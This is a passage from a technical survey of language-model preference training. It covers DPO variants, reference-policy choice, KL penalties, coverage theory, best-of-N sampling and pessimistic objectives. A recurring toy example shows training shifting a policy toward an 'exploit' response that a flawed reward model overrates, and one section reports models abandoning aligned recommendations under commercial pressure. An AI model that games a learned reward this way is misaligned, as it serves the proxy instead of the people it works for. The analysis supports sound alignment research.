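Liu, Liu and Cohan also removed the reference policy from the loss, leaving only β log π(y_w) − β log π(y_l) inside σ. They prove that this corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy, so removing the reference amounts to replacing it with one that assigns equal probability to every string of tokens. Such a loss does not favour English over gibberish, so any fluency the model keeps comes from its starting weights and from ending training early enough.

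The Mistral model scored 12.84 this way, against 16.25 with its SFT reference. Its answers averaged about 745 tokens, compared with 359 under DPO and 205 before training. It also ranked more pairs correctly, 70% against 61%. A third version, whose reference was the SFT model's probability for the response without the prompt, scored 13.63. All three beat the untrained model, so the reference policy helped in this experiment but was not essential.

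Methods designed to work without a reference put something else in its place. SLiC-HF, an early one, penalises the model until the preferred response leads by a set margin, and adds a supervised term that keeps raising the probability of a good answer. ORPO also adds a supervised term, on the preferred responses. (That kind of term has another interpretation, as a form of pessimism, which belongs with the pessimistic objectives.) SimPO has no supervised term. Its loss on a pair is

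−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens and γ is a fixed margin. Dividing by length removes the disadvantage of long answers. The margin does some of the reference policy's work. In DPO, the reference policy's own log ratio for a pair sets the level that the trained policy has to exceed, whereas SimPO uses the same level for every pair. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, typical settings for this loss, the average log-probability per token has to be 0.48 higher for the preferred response.

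Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on tuning. ORPO scored 14.7, which beat the original DPO version of the Mistral model, trained with β = 0.1, but is lower than the 16.25 that Liu, Liu and Cohan obtained by lowering DPO's β. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, SimPO's developers report 44.7 for SimPO, 40.3 for DPO and 28.5 for ORPO, in results that Lee and colleagues reproduce. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched settings for SimPO and DPO again and found SimPO clearly ahead on two models fresh from SFT, and DPO slightly ahead on two that their developers had already tuned more extensively. They also warn that SimPO carries a greater risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. Chat benchmarks would not necessarily reveal this.

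### Does a stronger reference help?

If the SFT model passes on its weaknesses, a better model might make a better reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried two such models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on their own. The table gives the best result over all values of β.

| Model in training | Before DPO | SFT model as reference | Mistral-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
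|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 SFT | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model did not always give better results. Mistral gained four points with its close relative Mistral-v0.2 as the reference, but lost about one with the much more capable Llama 3. Tulu, which descends from Llama 2, did best with Llama 3 and fell below its starting score with Mistral-v0.2. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference must be compatible with the model being trained, probably through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data.

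The evidence for this is thin. It consists of four pairings, and Tulu's gain from Llama 3 is 0.7 points on a test of 804 prompts, where chance could produce a difference of about a point. The researchers also had no independent measure of compatibility. They considered KL divergence between the models but expected the estimates to be too noisy. A shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, does not seem necessary, because Tulu and Llama 3 use different ones.

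The best β was also much larger with a suitable outside reference: 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for the SFT model. The gradient of the DPO loss suggests why. Each pair pulls on the model with a weight of

λ = σ( β log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − β log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) ).

When β is large, λ is near 1 while the policy separates the two responses less than the reference does, and near 0 once it separates them more. The reference therefore sets a target for each pair. If the reference is the SFT model, the policy starts at its target, and a large β ends learning almost immediately. If the reference is a better model, the policy improves by reaching the target. On this view, the Mistral model was partly learning to imitate Mistral-v0.2, which fits the result that its score came close to the reference's but did not pass it.

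Pan and colleagues build a method, Pre-DPO, on this weighting. They point out that under the usual default, λ starts at 0.5 for every pair, so the reference policy initially gives no information about which pairs to weight more heavily. Pre-DPO uses no outside model and first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. It then returns to the original SFT model and trains it with DPO on the same data, using the first trained model as a "guiding" reference.

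The Pre-DPO experiments used two versions each of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The average gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.5 points. The largest was on a Llama model, which scored 13.1 with SimPO alone and 18.1 with Pre-DPO using the SimPO model as guide. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the score fell slightly in one of the eight comparisons, from 33.1 to 32.6. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains. Two passes of ordinary DPO, which use the same amount of computation, took the tuned Llama model to 35.2, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3. The best β was again larger than for ordinary DPO in nearly every case.

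However, the guide seems to help mainly with pairs it has seen. When the researchers split a dataset in half, a guide trained on the same half raised the score from 11.6 to 13.9 in one case, while a guide trained on the opposite half raised it to 12.9. In the other case, the same-half guide raised the score from 13.9 to 14.1, and the opposite-half guide did not help, giving 13.8. Liu, Liu and Cohan had tried essentially the same procedure on their Mistral model a year earlier. The trained model scored 16.75 at the best of five values of β, against 16.24 for the guide, and did worse than the guide at the other four. The improvement is probably real, but its size varies a lot between models.

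The guide gives more weight to pairs that it ranks as labeled and less to pairs that it still gets wrong. The lower weight helps when those labels are mistakes, but it does harm that a chat benchmark would not detect when they record something rare and important that the first round of training failed to teach.

### Setting the penalty for each example

A developer can also keep the reference policy and vary how strongly it applies. In ε-DPO, Lee and colleagues choose β separately for each preference pair by asking whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two responses better. Training extra models to test this would take far too much compute, so they approximate the answer from numbers that DPO has already computed. They extrapolate a little beyond the current model, away from the reference policy, to imitate a smaller β, and interpolate back towards the reference to imitate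 a larger one. If the log ratio between the preferred and rejected responses improves steadily towards the smaller β, that pair uses β/(1 + ε). If it improves steadily towards the larger β, the pair uses β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

On the Llama 3 model, ε-DPO scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.7 for SimPO. On a Mistral model, it beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, 35.6 to 32.1, but trailed it on Arena-Hard, 17.2 to 21.0.

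Researchers disagree about which pairs should get the larger β. An earlier method, β-DPO, raises β for batches in which the implicit rewards of the two responses are far apart, on the theory that the model has little left to learn from such pairs. Lee and colleagues found that their rule, ε-DPO, does the opposite and raises β mostly for pairs that confuse the model. In DPO a larger β also scales up the gradient, so ε-DPO gives confusing pairs more weight, whereas Pre-DPO gives less weight to pairs that are hard to learn. Both methods report gains over plain DPO, so we evidently can't determine from benchmark scores alone what the reference policy should do for a given example.

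The exact formula for the best policy assumes a fixed β and a fixed reference. If β changes from pair to pair and from step to step, there is no single value for calculating how far the finished model could have moved from the reference.

### Several references at once

A developer who doesn't want to inherit one model's peculiarities could hold the policy close to several. In *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) replace the single penalty with a weighted sum, β Σᵢ αᵢ KL(π ‖ π_ref,i), where the weights αᵢ add up to one. Earlier work had only an approximate solution. They show that the sum equals the KL divergence from a single combined policy, plus a constant. The combined policy is the weighted geometric mean of the references,

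π̄(y) = Πᵢ π_ref,i(y)^αᵢ / F,

where F rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The best policy is then the usual tilt applied to π̄.

If any one reference assigns a response zero probability, so does their geometric mean, π̄. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, so a reference that gives a response a very low probability usually makes it less likely under π̄ without ruling it out. In the four-response example, the two versions of the reference policy produce the exploit once in a thousand and once in a million tries. Their equally weighted geometric mean produces it about three times in 100,000. At β = 0.3, the exploit then gets 8% of the probability after training, compared with 73% under the first reference alone and 0.3% under the second. If the reference were the ordinary average of the two policies, the exploit would get more than half. Aminian and colleagues show that forward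 KL penalties lead to the ordinary average, which keeps every response that any of the references supports. Reverse KL is therefore more cautious when only some references make a harmful response likely, but it is also more restrictive when only one of them has a useful skill.

They also bound how far the result falls short of the policy that the same penalty would produce with the true reward. For n preference pairs and reverse KL, the shortfall in penalised score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the shortfall in true reward in proportion to 1/√n. With forward KL, both shrink as 1/√n. The constants are so large that the rates guarantee little for datasets of realistic size. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, 64,000 pairs, only two candidate reward functions and the best possible coverage, the bound on the penalised shortfall at 95% confidence is about 4, although the shortfall could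 never exceed 2. The algorithm also needs labelled responses drawn from π̄, which is difficult with language models because F is a sum over every possible response.

### Who chooses the reference

Only whoever trains the model has these options. Most organisations use a commercial model that someone else has aligned. In *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Park (2026) argues that the vendor's choices limit what these organisations can get from the model. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a system can produce in a given situation. Park models it as every distribution over recommendations whose KL divergence from the system's neutral behaviour is at most some budget κ. Prompts and workflows can change the system's behaviour within this set, but only the vendor can enlarge it.

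When the system chooses between two options, reversing its usual recommendation means bringing the probability of that recommendation below one half. This takes at least 0.51 nats if the system normally recommends the option 90% of the time, 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. The same two-bin inequality limits how common a rare harm can become, but here the rare event is something the customer wants.

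Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. Each had an option in line with common alignment goals and one that favoured the firm's commercial interests. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either halt production and find the source or keep producing and monitor the levels. Park then added a sentence or two of pressure, such as a warning that bankruptcy was likely within months, and counted how often the majority recommendation switched away from the aligned option.

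| Model | Dilemmas where it initially favoured the aligned option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

In a second test, the two Llama models ranked the claims of five groups in decisions such as cutting costs. The model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings before alignment and 28% after, while the share with customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The rankings were almost as lopsided as before, so alignment had replaced one set of priorities with another.

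The comparison between the Llama models is good evidence that post-training shifts a model's defaults and makes them harder to move. But part of the contrast arises because the unaligned model's preferences were weak to begin with. In the ten dilemmas where it favoured the aligned option, it did so only 58% of the time on average, so a slight push was enough. Park's stronger claim, that better prompting cannot solve the problem, goes beyond the evidence, because the prompts were deliberately simple and nobody outside the vendors can observe κ. It is also doubtful that such a fixed budget exists. A KL penalty in training keeps a model close to its reference policy on each prompt, but it doesn't limit how differently the model may respond to two different prompts. Some of this rigidity is also the purpose of alignment, since many people would want a system to keep recommending that the food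 plant halt production.

Park leaves out organisations that run and align their own models. These organisations can choose the reference policy, but if they start from a vendor's aligned release and follow the usual default, that release becomes the reference. The vendor's preferences then remain wherever the organisation's labellers have none.

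## Coverage: what data from the baseline can show about other policies

Labellers judge responses from the data distribution, but users receive responses from the trained policy. In the four-response example, the policy trained at β = 0.3 gives the exploit more often than any other response, but even careful labellers have probably never seen it.

Coverage is how well data from one policy represent the responses of another. Most guarantees for alignment training contain a coverage coefficient, and its size often determines whether the guarantee is meaningful.

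### Three definitions

The definitions are simplest when the labelled responses come from the reference policy, as Song and colleagues assume in their analysis. Global coverage is the most demanding. It requires a single constant C_glo such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y.

One possible policy gives the rarest response every time, so C_glo is at least one divided by that response's reference probability. C_glo is therefore 1,000 in the example, or a million with the rarer exploit. For a language model, it is at least the number of possible responses, which is 10⁵⁰⁰ for 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

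Local coverage requires a cap on the density ratio only for policies within a KL divergence ε of the reference policy. In the example, the cap is about 37 when ε is 0.1 nats and about 800 when ε is 5 nats.

Single-policy coverage concerns one policy at a time. Its usual coefficient is the average density ratio over the policy's own responses,

C^π = the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses y drawn from π,

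although some theorems use the policy's largest density ratio instead. The reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1.

This average is useful because it converts accuracy on the data into accuracy on the new policy. Let Δ be the error of the learned reward, r̂ − r*. The average of Δ over π equals the average over π_ref of Δ times the density ratio. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to that product gives

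|average of Δ over π| ≤ √(C^π · average of Δ² over π_ref).

In the example, Δ is 3 for the exploit and zero for everything else, so the mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which makes the reward model look very accurate.

| Policy | KL from reference | C^π | Largest density ratio | Limit on average reward error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
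| trained at β = 1 | 0.04 | 1.15 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| always excellent | 2.31 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| trained at β = 0.3 | 4.54 | 533 | 730 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| always exploit | 6.91 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The policy trained at β = 0.3 reaches the limit almost exactly because the learned reward is wrong where the density ratio is largest.

KL divergence gives a lower bound on C^π but no useful upper bound. C^π is always at least exp(KL), which is 94 for the β = 0.3 policy, and that policy's actual C^π is more than five times as large. The gap can be much larger. If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto a response whose reference probability was e⁻¹⁰⁰, its KL divergence stays below 1 nat while C^π exceeds 10³⁹.

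Ideally, a theorem would need the data to cover only the comparator. In the example, the always-excellent policy has a coefficient of 10.1, so the data provide a good deal of information about it, but ordinary training at β = 0.3 still converges to the exploit. Covering a good policy is enough only if the algorithm also penalizes policies that the data cover poorly, as pessimistic algorithms do. For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF has no meaningful guarantee under single-policy coverage.

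### Why DPO needs more coverage than online training

Song and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO need different kinds of coverage, even though both start from the same penalised objective and were at first treated as equivalent. They call RLHF "online" because it samples new responses from the model during training. In their analysis, a learned reward, fitted once to the original preference pairs, scores these responses, so RLHF uses no new preference labels. DPO is "offline" because it uses only the responses already in the dataset.

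Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is only 0.01 too low for each of the other two. At β = 0.1, each of them then gets exp(−0.01/0.1), or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The ideal policy divides all its probability between these two, so the missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which no labeller has judged. The reverse KL is then infinite, so the penalised score is minus infinity.

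Preference pairs constrain DPO even less than this. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change it. The loss can therefore be the same whether the third response has 95% of the probability or 9.5%. DPO fails in the same way in Liu, Lu and colleagues' example with responses a, b and c.

The KL divergence is infinite in this example only because the reference policy gives the third response zero probability, whereas a language model gives every response some probability. If the reference policy gave that response a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, the divergence would be about 47 nats. Probability can still shift to responses outside the dataset without penalty, because DPO's loss includes the reference policy but is computed only on the responses in the dataset.

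Under global coverage, DPO does have a guarantee. If the mean squared error of its implicit reward under the reference policy is e, then its penalised score falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C_glo · √e. The proof bounds the shortfall by the difference between two reward errors, one on a response from the optimal policy and one on a response from the trained policy. The data may not represent either policy's distribution, so the proof replaces both with π_ref. Each replacement adds a factor of C_glo to the bound on the mean squared difference, and taking the square root reduces the combined factor of C_glo² to C_glo.

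The guarantee for online training has the same form, with the local constant in place of C_glo. It works because an online method can calculate the KL penalty on the model's own responses. The best policy under the penalised objective must score at least as well as π_ref, whose penalty is zero, so β · KL can't exceed the gain in average learned reward. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, this means

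KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

Without the limit on the learned reward, online training could fail on the same three responses. Song and colleagues consider assuming such a limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing similar limits DPO's implicit reward.

For long responses, the local condition is scarcely easier to meet than the global one, because it must hold for every policy in the KL ball. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the ball has a radius of 20 nats, and Song and colleagues warn that density ratios inside a ball can grow exponentially with its radius. Even a small ball allows very large ratios. Suppose we mix a share α of a response with reference probability p into the reference policy. The KL divergence is at most α · ln(1/p), so a ball of radius ε contains the mixture with α = ε / ln(1/p), and the density ratio for that response is then at least ε /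 (p · ln(1/p)). For ε = 0.1 and p = e⁻¹⁰⁰, that is more than 10⁴⁰.

The proof requires bounded density ratios only for the optimal policy and the trained policy, which is less than the definition requires. If the true reward also lies between −R and R, both ratios stay below Kang's cap, which is 485 million at R = 1 and β = 0.1. At that cap, even ignoring the theorem's other constants, keeping the shortfall below 0.1 would require a reward model with a typical error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The separation between DPO and online training therefore correctly describes what each method can control, but it doesn't give a usable guarantee for either at such settings.

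Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, build on the local condition. Their method tries small random changes to the model's weights and records which ones make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The basic version discards any update that would move the policy beyond a KL radius τ from the reference. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best policy inside that radius by at most C_τ times the square root of its error on pairs of reference responses. They also state that the KL limit does not imply coverage, which they assume separately. The theorem does not apply to their practical version, which only slows down as the model drifts, using a measure averaged over tokens.

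### Adding an online penalty to DPO

If DPO's weakness is that its penalty covers only responses in the dataset, a developer can add a penalty that also covers other responses. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on labelled pairs, then samples responses from the current model and uses them to penalise the model's reverse KL from the reference policy. The sampled responses need no labels or reward model.

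They tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, with two sizes of the Pythia model and three runs of each method. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL (nats) | HyPO KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The improvement on the larger model is well outside the variation between runs. The improvement on the smaller model is less certain, since each method's win rate had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. HyPO also drifted less when training continued for five passes over the data. It still had a lower win rate than full online RLHF, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

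In a second experiment, they trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also penalised long responses in this experiment, which may explain part of the difference. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and three with DPO.

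An online penalty reduces drift and seems to improve the models, but 27 nats is still far from the reference policy. At that distance, the two-bin bound on rare events barely restricts the trained policy, even for behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a billion responses.

### Are the coefficients ever small?

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, doubt that coverage is ever good enough for language models. They read an average density ratio above exp(25), or about 72 billion, from training curves that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 nats between two chat models from one family, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B, on 15,000 prompts. A developer who collected responses from the larger model to align the smaller one would be using data distributed very differently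 from the smaller model's own responses.

The TL;DR experiment supports the same conclusion. Since C^π is at least exp(KL), DPO's KL of 44.9 nats on the smaller model implies a coefficient above 10¹⁹, and HyPO's KL of 27.1 nats implies one above 500 billion. With a coefficient of 500 billion, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound guarantees an average reward error below 0.1 only if the typical error on reference responses is about one ten-millionth.

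Density ratios get this large because they multiply along a response. The most direct way to judge a new policy from old data is to weight each recorded outcome by its density ratio. Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that if the ratio for a single step can reach C, the ratio for H steps can reach C^H, and the amount of data this method needs grows in proportion. If a new policy makes every token in a 300-token response 10% more likely, the density ratio for that response is 1.1³⁰⁰, or about 2.6 trillion. In other areas of reinforcement learning, different sequences of actions often lead to the same situation, so an algorithm can pool the data from them. This isn't possible with raw text, because every sequence of tokens is a new situation.

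However, density ratios ignore relationships between responses that a reward model uses. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, each described by two features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, so the responses are worth 1, 5.5 and 10. (Their printed example has the two weights reversed, which would make the last response the worst.) Labellers compare only the first two responses. If the reward model is linear in the features, the gap of 4.5 between those responses fixes the gap between the first and the third at 9. The data therefore cover the third response, although its density ratio to the data is infinite.

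They found the same in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. Both DPO and online training raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the average probability of the preferred responses in the data. When they instead used 500 responses with no features in common, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but without any information about which were good.

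This weakens the argument from exp(25). The coefficient in Ye and colleagues' own theorem compares the error that a candidate preference model could make on the target policies with its error on the data, so it accounts for generalisation, unlike a density ratio. Large density ratios allow this coefficient to be large but don't guarantee it. For a neural reward model, the coefficient depends on how the model generalises to responses that an optimiser has selected, and the overoptimization curves suggest that it often generalises badly.

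### What fresh labels change

A developer can ask labellers to judge the trained model's own responses instead of relying on old data. In the four-response example, about 73 of every hundred responses from the β = 0.3 policy are exploits, so labellers would quickly find that the exploit is worthless. Training again from the original reference policy with the corrected reward, still at β = 0.3, raises the expected true reward from 0.194 to 0.718.

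Fresh labels work well here because the error was an overestimate. Training makes responses with inflated rewards more common, so labellers see them. Underestimates are harder to correct. If the reward model wrongly scored a rare but brilliant response at zero, training would make that response even rarer, and labellers would almost never see it. To find it, the developer has to explore, which means deliberately generating responses whose predicted rewards are low or uncertain.

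Ye and colleagues build exploration into their online algorithm. In each round, the algorithm picks one policy that is the best guess from the labels so far, and a second that differs from it in the way the labels leave most uncertain. Labellers compare responses from the two. The number of rounds in the resulting guarantee depends on the eluder coefficient instead of the coverage coefficient. The eluder coefficient measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier responses can still be wrong about new ones.

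In practice, they replaced the exploring policy with the best of four drafts from the current model, picked in a tournament. They started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, used another model's preferences as labels, and ran three rounds. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, without length correction, was 4.6% for the SFT model and 17.7% after online training. Offline DPO and IPO, a related method that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, both reached about 9.3%. The tournament also gave the online method extra information about which drafts were good, so better coverage may not explain all of the gain.

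Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the labels an algorithm needs separately from the responses it generates. They study policies that tilt the reference by a linear function of d features, with rewards between 0 and R and new feedback collected throughout training. Let C be the largest density ratio of the optimal penalised policy to the reference. An online version of DPO that only labels the current model's responses can need about min(C, exp(R/β)) labels, so fresh labels alone don't remove the coverage requirement. An algorithm with an exploration bonus needs only about d²/ε² labels to come within ε of the optimum, however poor the coverage.

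But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must, in the worst case, draw at least about min(C, exp(R/β)) responses from the model. Exploration can reduce the number of labels needed, but the model still has to generate a good response before anyone can label it. They also give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in C. It needs extra sampling from the base model, the model from which training starts, and they prove that changing the training objective alone can't match it efficiently.

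### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also leave the base model unchanged and use best-of-N sampling to select among its responses. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that if the model gives a good response with probability γ, then (1/γ) · ln(1/δ) responses are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − δ. A 99% chance requires about 4,600 responses if γ is one in a thousand and 4.6 million if it is one in a million.

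Having a good draft is no use without a way to recognise it. With the learned reward from the four-response example as the judge, best-of-N sampling from the reference policy gives these results:

| Number of drafts | 1 | 10 | 33 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an exploit is among them | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Expected true reward | 0.549 | 0.884 | 0.958 | 0.905 | 0.368 |

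The method does best with 33 drafts, where it scores far higher than any KL-penalised policy in the example. None of those policies scored much above 0.60. Using N drafts can make a response at most N times as likely as before, so with 33 drafts the exploit's probability can't exceed 3.3%. A KL penalty doesn't cap this increase. The protection weakens as N grows, and with a thousand drafts the method usually selects the exploit.

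Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this rise and fall is general. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the base model's responses, and C^π* the single-policy coefficient of the comparator. Up to constants and a logarithm, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most

C^π* / N + √N · e.

Generating more drafts makes it more likely that one is as good as the comparator's answer, which shrinks the left-hand term. It also brings in rarer responses, where the reward model is less reliable, and this increases the right-hand term. The best number of drafts, N, balances the two terms and gives a shortfall of roughly (C^π* · e²)^(1/3).

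There is also a proven limit on every method that uses the same base model and learned reward. For any coverage level of at least 16 that the base model permits, there are cases in which the shortfall is at least ¼ · √(C^π* · e²). If the coefficient C^π* is 100 and the typical error e is 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25, and more computation can't reduce it below that. Best-of-N doesn't generally reach this limit even with the ideal N, although it comes close if the comparator's largest density ratio is small. Applying a chi-squared penalty during sampling does reach it. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell with more drafts, as the theorem predicts.

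When an automatic checker can verify answers, the learned reward's errors disappear and coverage is the only remaining problem. For this case, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the coverage profile, which is the share of the comparator's responses that are at least N times likelier under the comparator than under the base model. The paper proves that the shortfall of best-of-N, with a number of drafts proportional to N, matches this share up to constant factors. A few responses with extreme likelihood ratios can make C^π huge, but they add little to the profile. If 0.1% of the comparator's responses are ones the base model never gives, C^π is infinite, but the profile is only 0.001 for large N.

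Coverage matters when choosing a base model, but developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average loss on next-token prediction. Cross-entropy differs by a constant from the forward KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. A small KL guarantees some coverage, since the coverage profile is at most KL / ln(N/e), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. But the KL over a whole response grows with its length, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. With a divergence of 10 nats, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most about 0.1 would take on the order of e¹⁰⁰ drafts.

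Actual coverage can be much better than that. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not. They also found that coverage could get worse late in training even as KL kept improving, and that coverage predicted success better than KL did when N was large. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore pick a worse starting point for later stages.

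### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

If training mostly makes existing good responses more common, the base model limits what training can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this idea by comparing base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. The comparison covered mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, and it used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

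The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The base models could also already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds the trained model's abilities. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while making it less likely to solve a hard problem over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from about 16% to 45%, because training has concentrated the model's probability on what already worked. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while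 the trained model has only about a 5% chance of solving the harder one.

The measurements are good evidence that this kind of concentration happens, but weaker evidence for a fixed boundary on what the base model can solve. Since no response has zero probability, any base model solves every problem with enough attempts, so "within the base model's reach" is meaningful only for a given number of attempts, k. When answers are short, a large k also lets more lucky guesses count as solutions.

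*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side of the dispute. A curriculum, which orders tasks from easier to harder, could get past the apparent limit by rewarding skills separately before the model has to combine them. Suppose a problem requires two independent skills, and the base model shows each once in a thousand attempts. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would take about a million attempts to produce a first reward. If easier problems exercise one skill at a time, the first reward on each comes after about a thousand attempts. Once training has raised both skills to 50%, the model solves the original problem one time in four.

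The final policy's density ratio to the original base model is then 250,000 on correct solutions, but learning each skill never required a ratio above 500. This is consistent with the lower bound from Foster and colleagues, which is for the worst case and doesn't assume that easier tasks teach parts of harder ones. They also show that, under stronger assumptions, exploring step by step requires coverage of individual tokens rather than whole responses. With a suitable sequence of tasks, each stage depends on how well the latest model covers the next task, so the original base model's coverage of the final task can be very poor.

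## Pessimistic objectives and the policy they are measured against

Pessimistic algorithms only need the data to cover one good policy, because they mark down any policy that the data cover poorly. With preference data, they also need a policy to compare against, and the choice of that policy affects both the trained policy and what can be proved about it.

### Scoring each policy by its worst case

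A pessimistic algorithm first finds the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable. It keeps that function and every other one that fits the preferences nearly as well. For each candidate policy, it computes the average reward under each function it kept and records the lowest of these averages. It then chooses the policy whose lowest average is highest.

Suppose in the four-response example that the comparisons determine the rewards of the plain, helpful and excellent responses as 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. No labeller has seen the exploit, so any reward for it between 0 and 3 fits the data. Ordinary training relies on one estimate of the exploit's reward, which happened to be 3, and moves towards the exploit. The pessimistic algorithm gives the always-exploit policy a worst-case score of 0 and the always-excellent policy a score of 1.0, so it chooses the excellent response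 even though the data don't establish that the exploit is worthless.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this caution can be necessary. They construct a four-response problem in which a policy that simply maximises the best-fitting reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons labellers provide. Their pessimistic algorithm's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

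### Why preference data force a subtraction

The example assumed that the plain response is worth 0.4, but preference data determine rewards only up to an added constant. If nothing limits the constant, every policy's worst case is minus infinity. Theorists usually require rewards to lie between 0 and some maximum, which makes the worst case finite but doesn't solve the problem. The least favourable constant then gives the lowest-rated response a reward of 0, so the algorithm in effect measures every policy against whichever response each reward function rates worst, and labellers may never have judged that response.

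Zhu and colleagues describe each response by a vector of features and assume that reward is a weighted sum of them. Their algorithm subtracts a fixed reference vector v from the features. A policy with average features φ_π scores

(φ_π − v) · θ̂ − f · ‖φ_π − v‖,

where θ̂ contains the best-fitting weights and f is the size of the statistical uncertainty. The norm ‖·‖ is large in directions about which the comparisons contain little information.

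In their illustration, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight of the feature they share. With v = 0, the norm of each response is about 1/√λ, where λ is a small constant that the algorithm adds to keep the norm finite. With v = (1, 0), the shared feature cancels, and neither norm exceeds 1.

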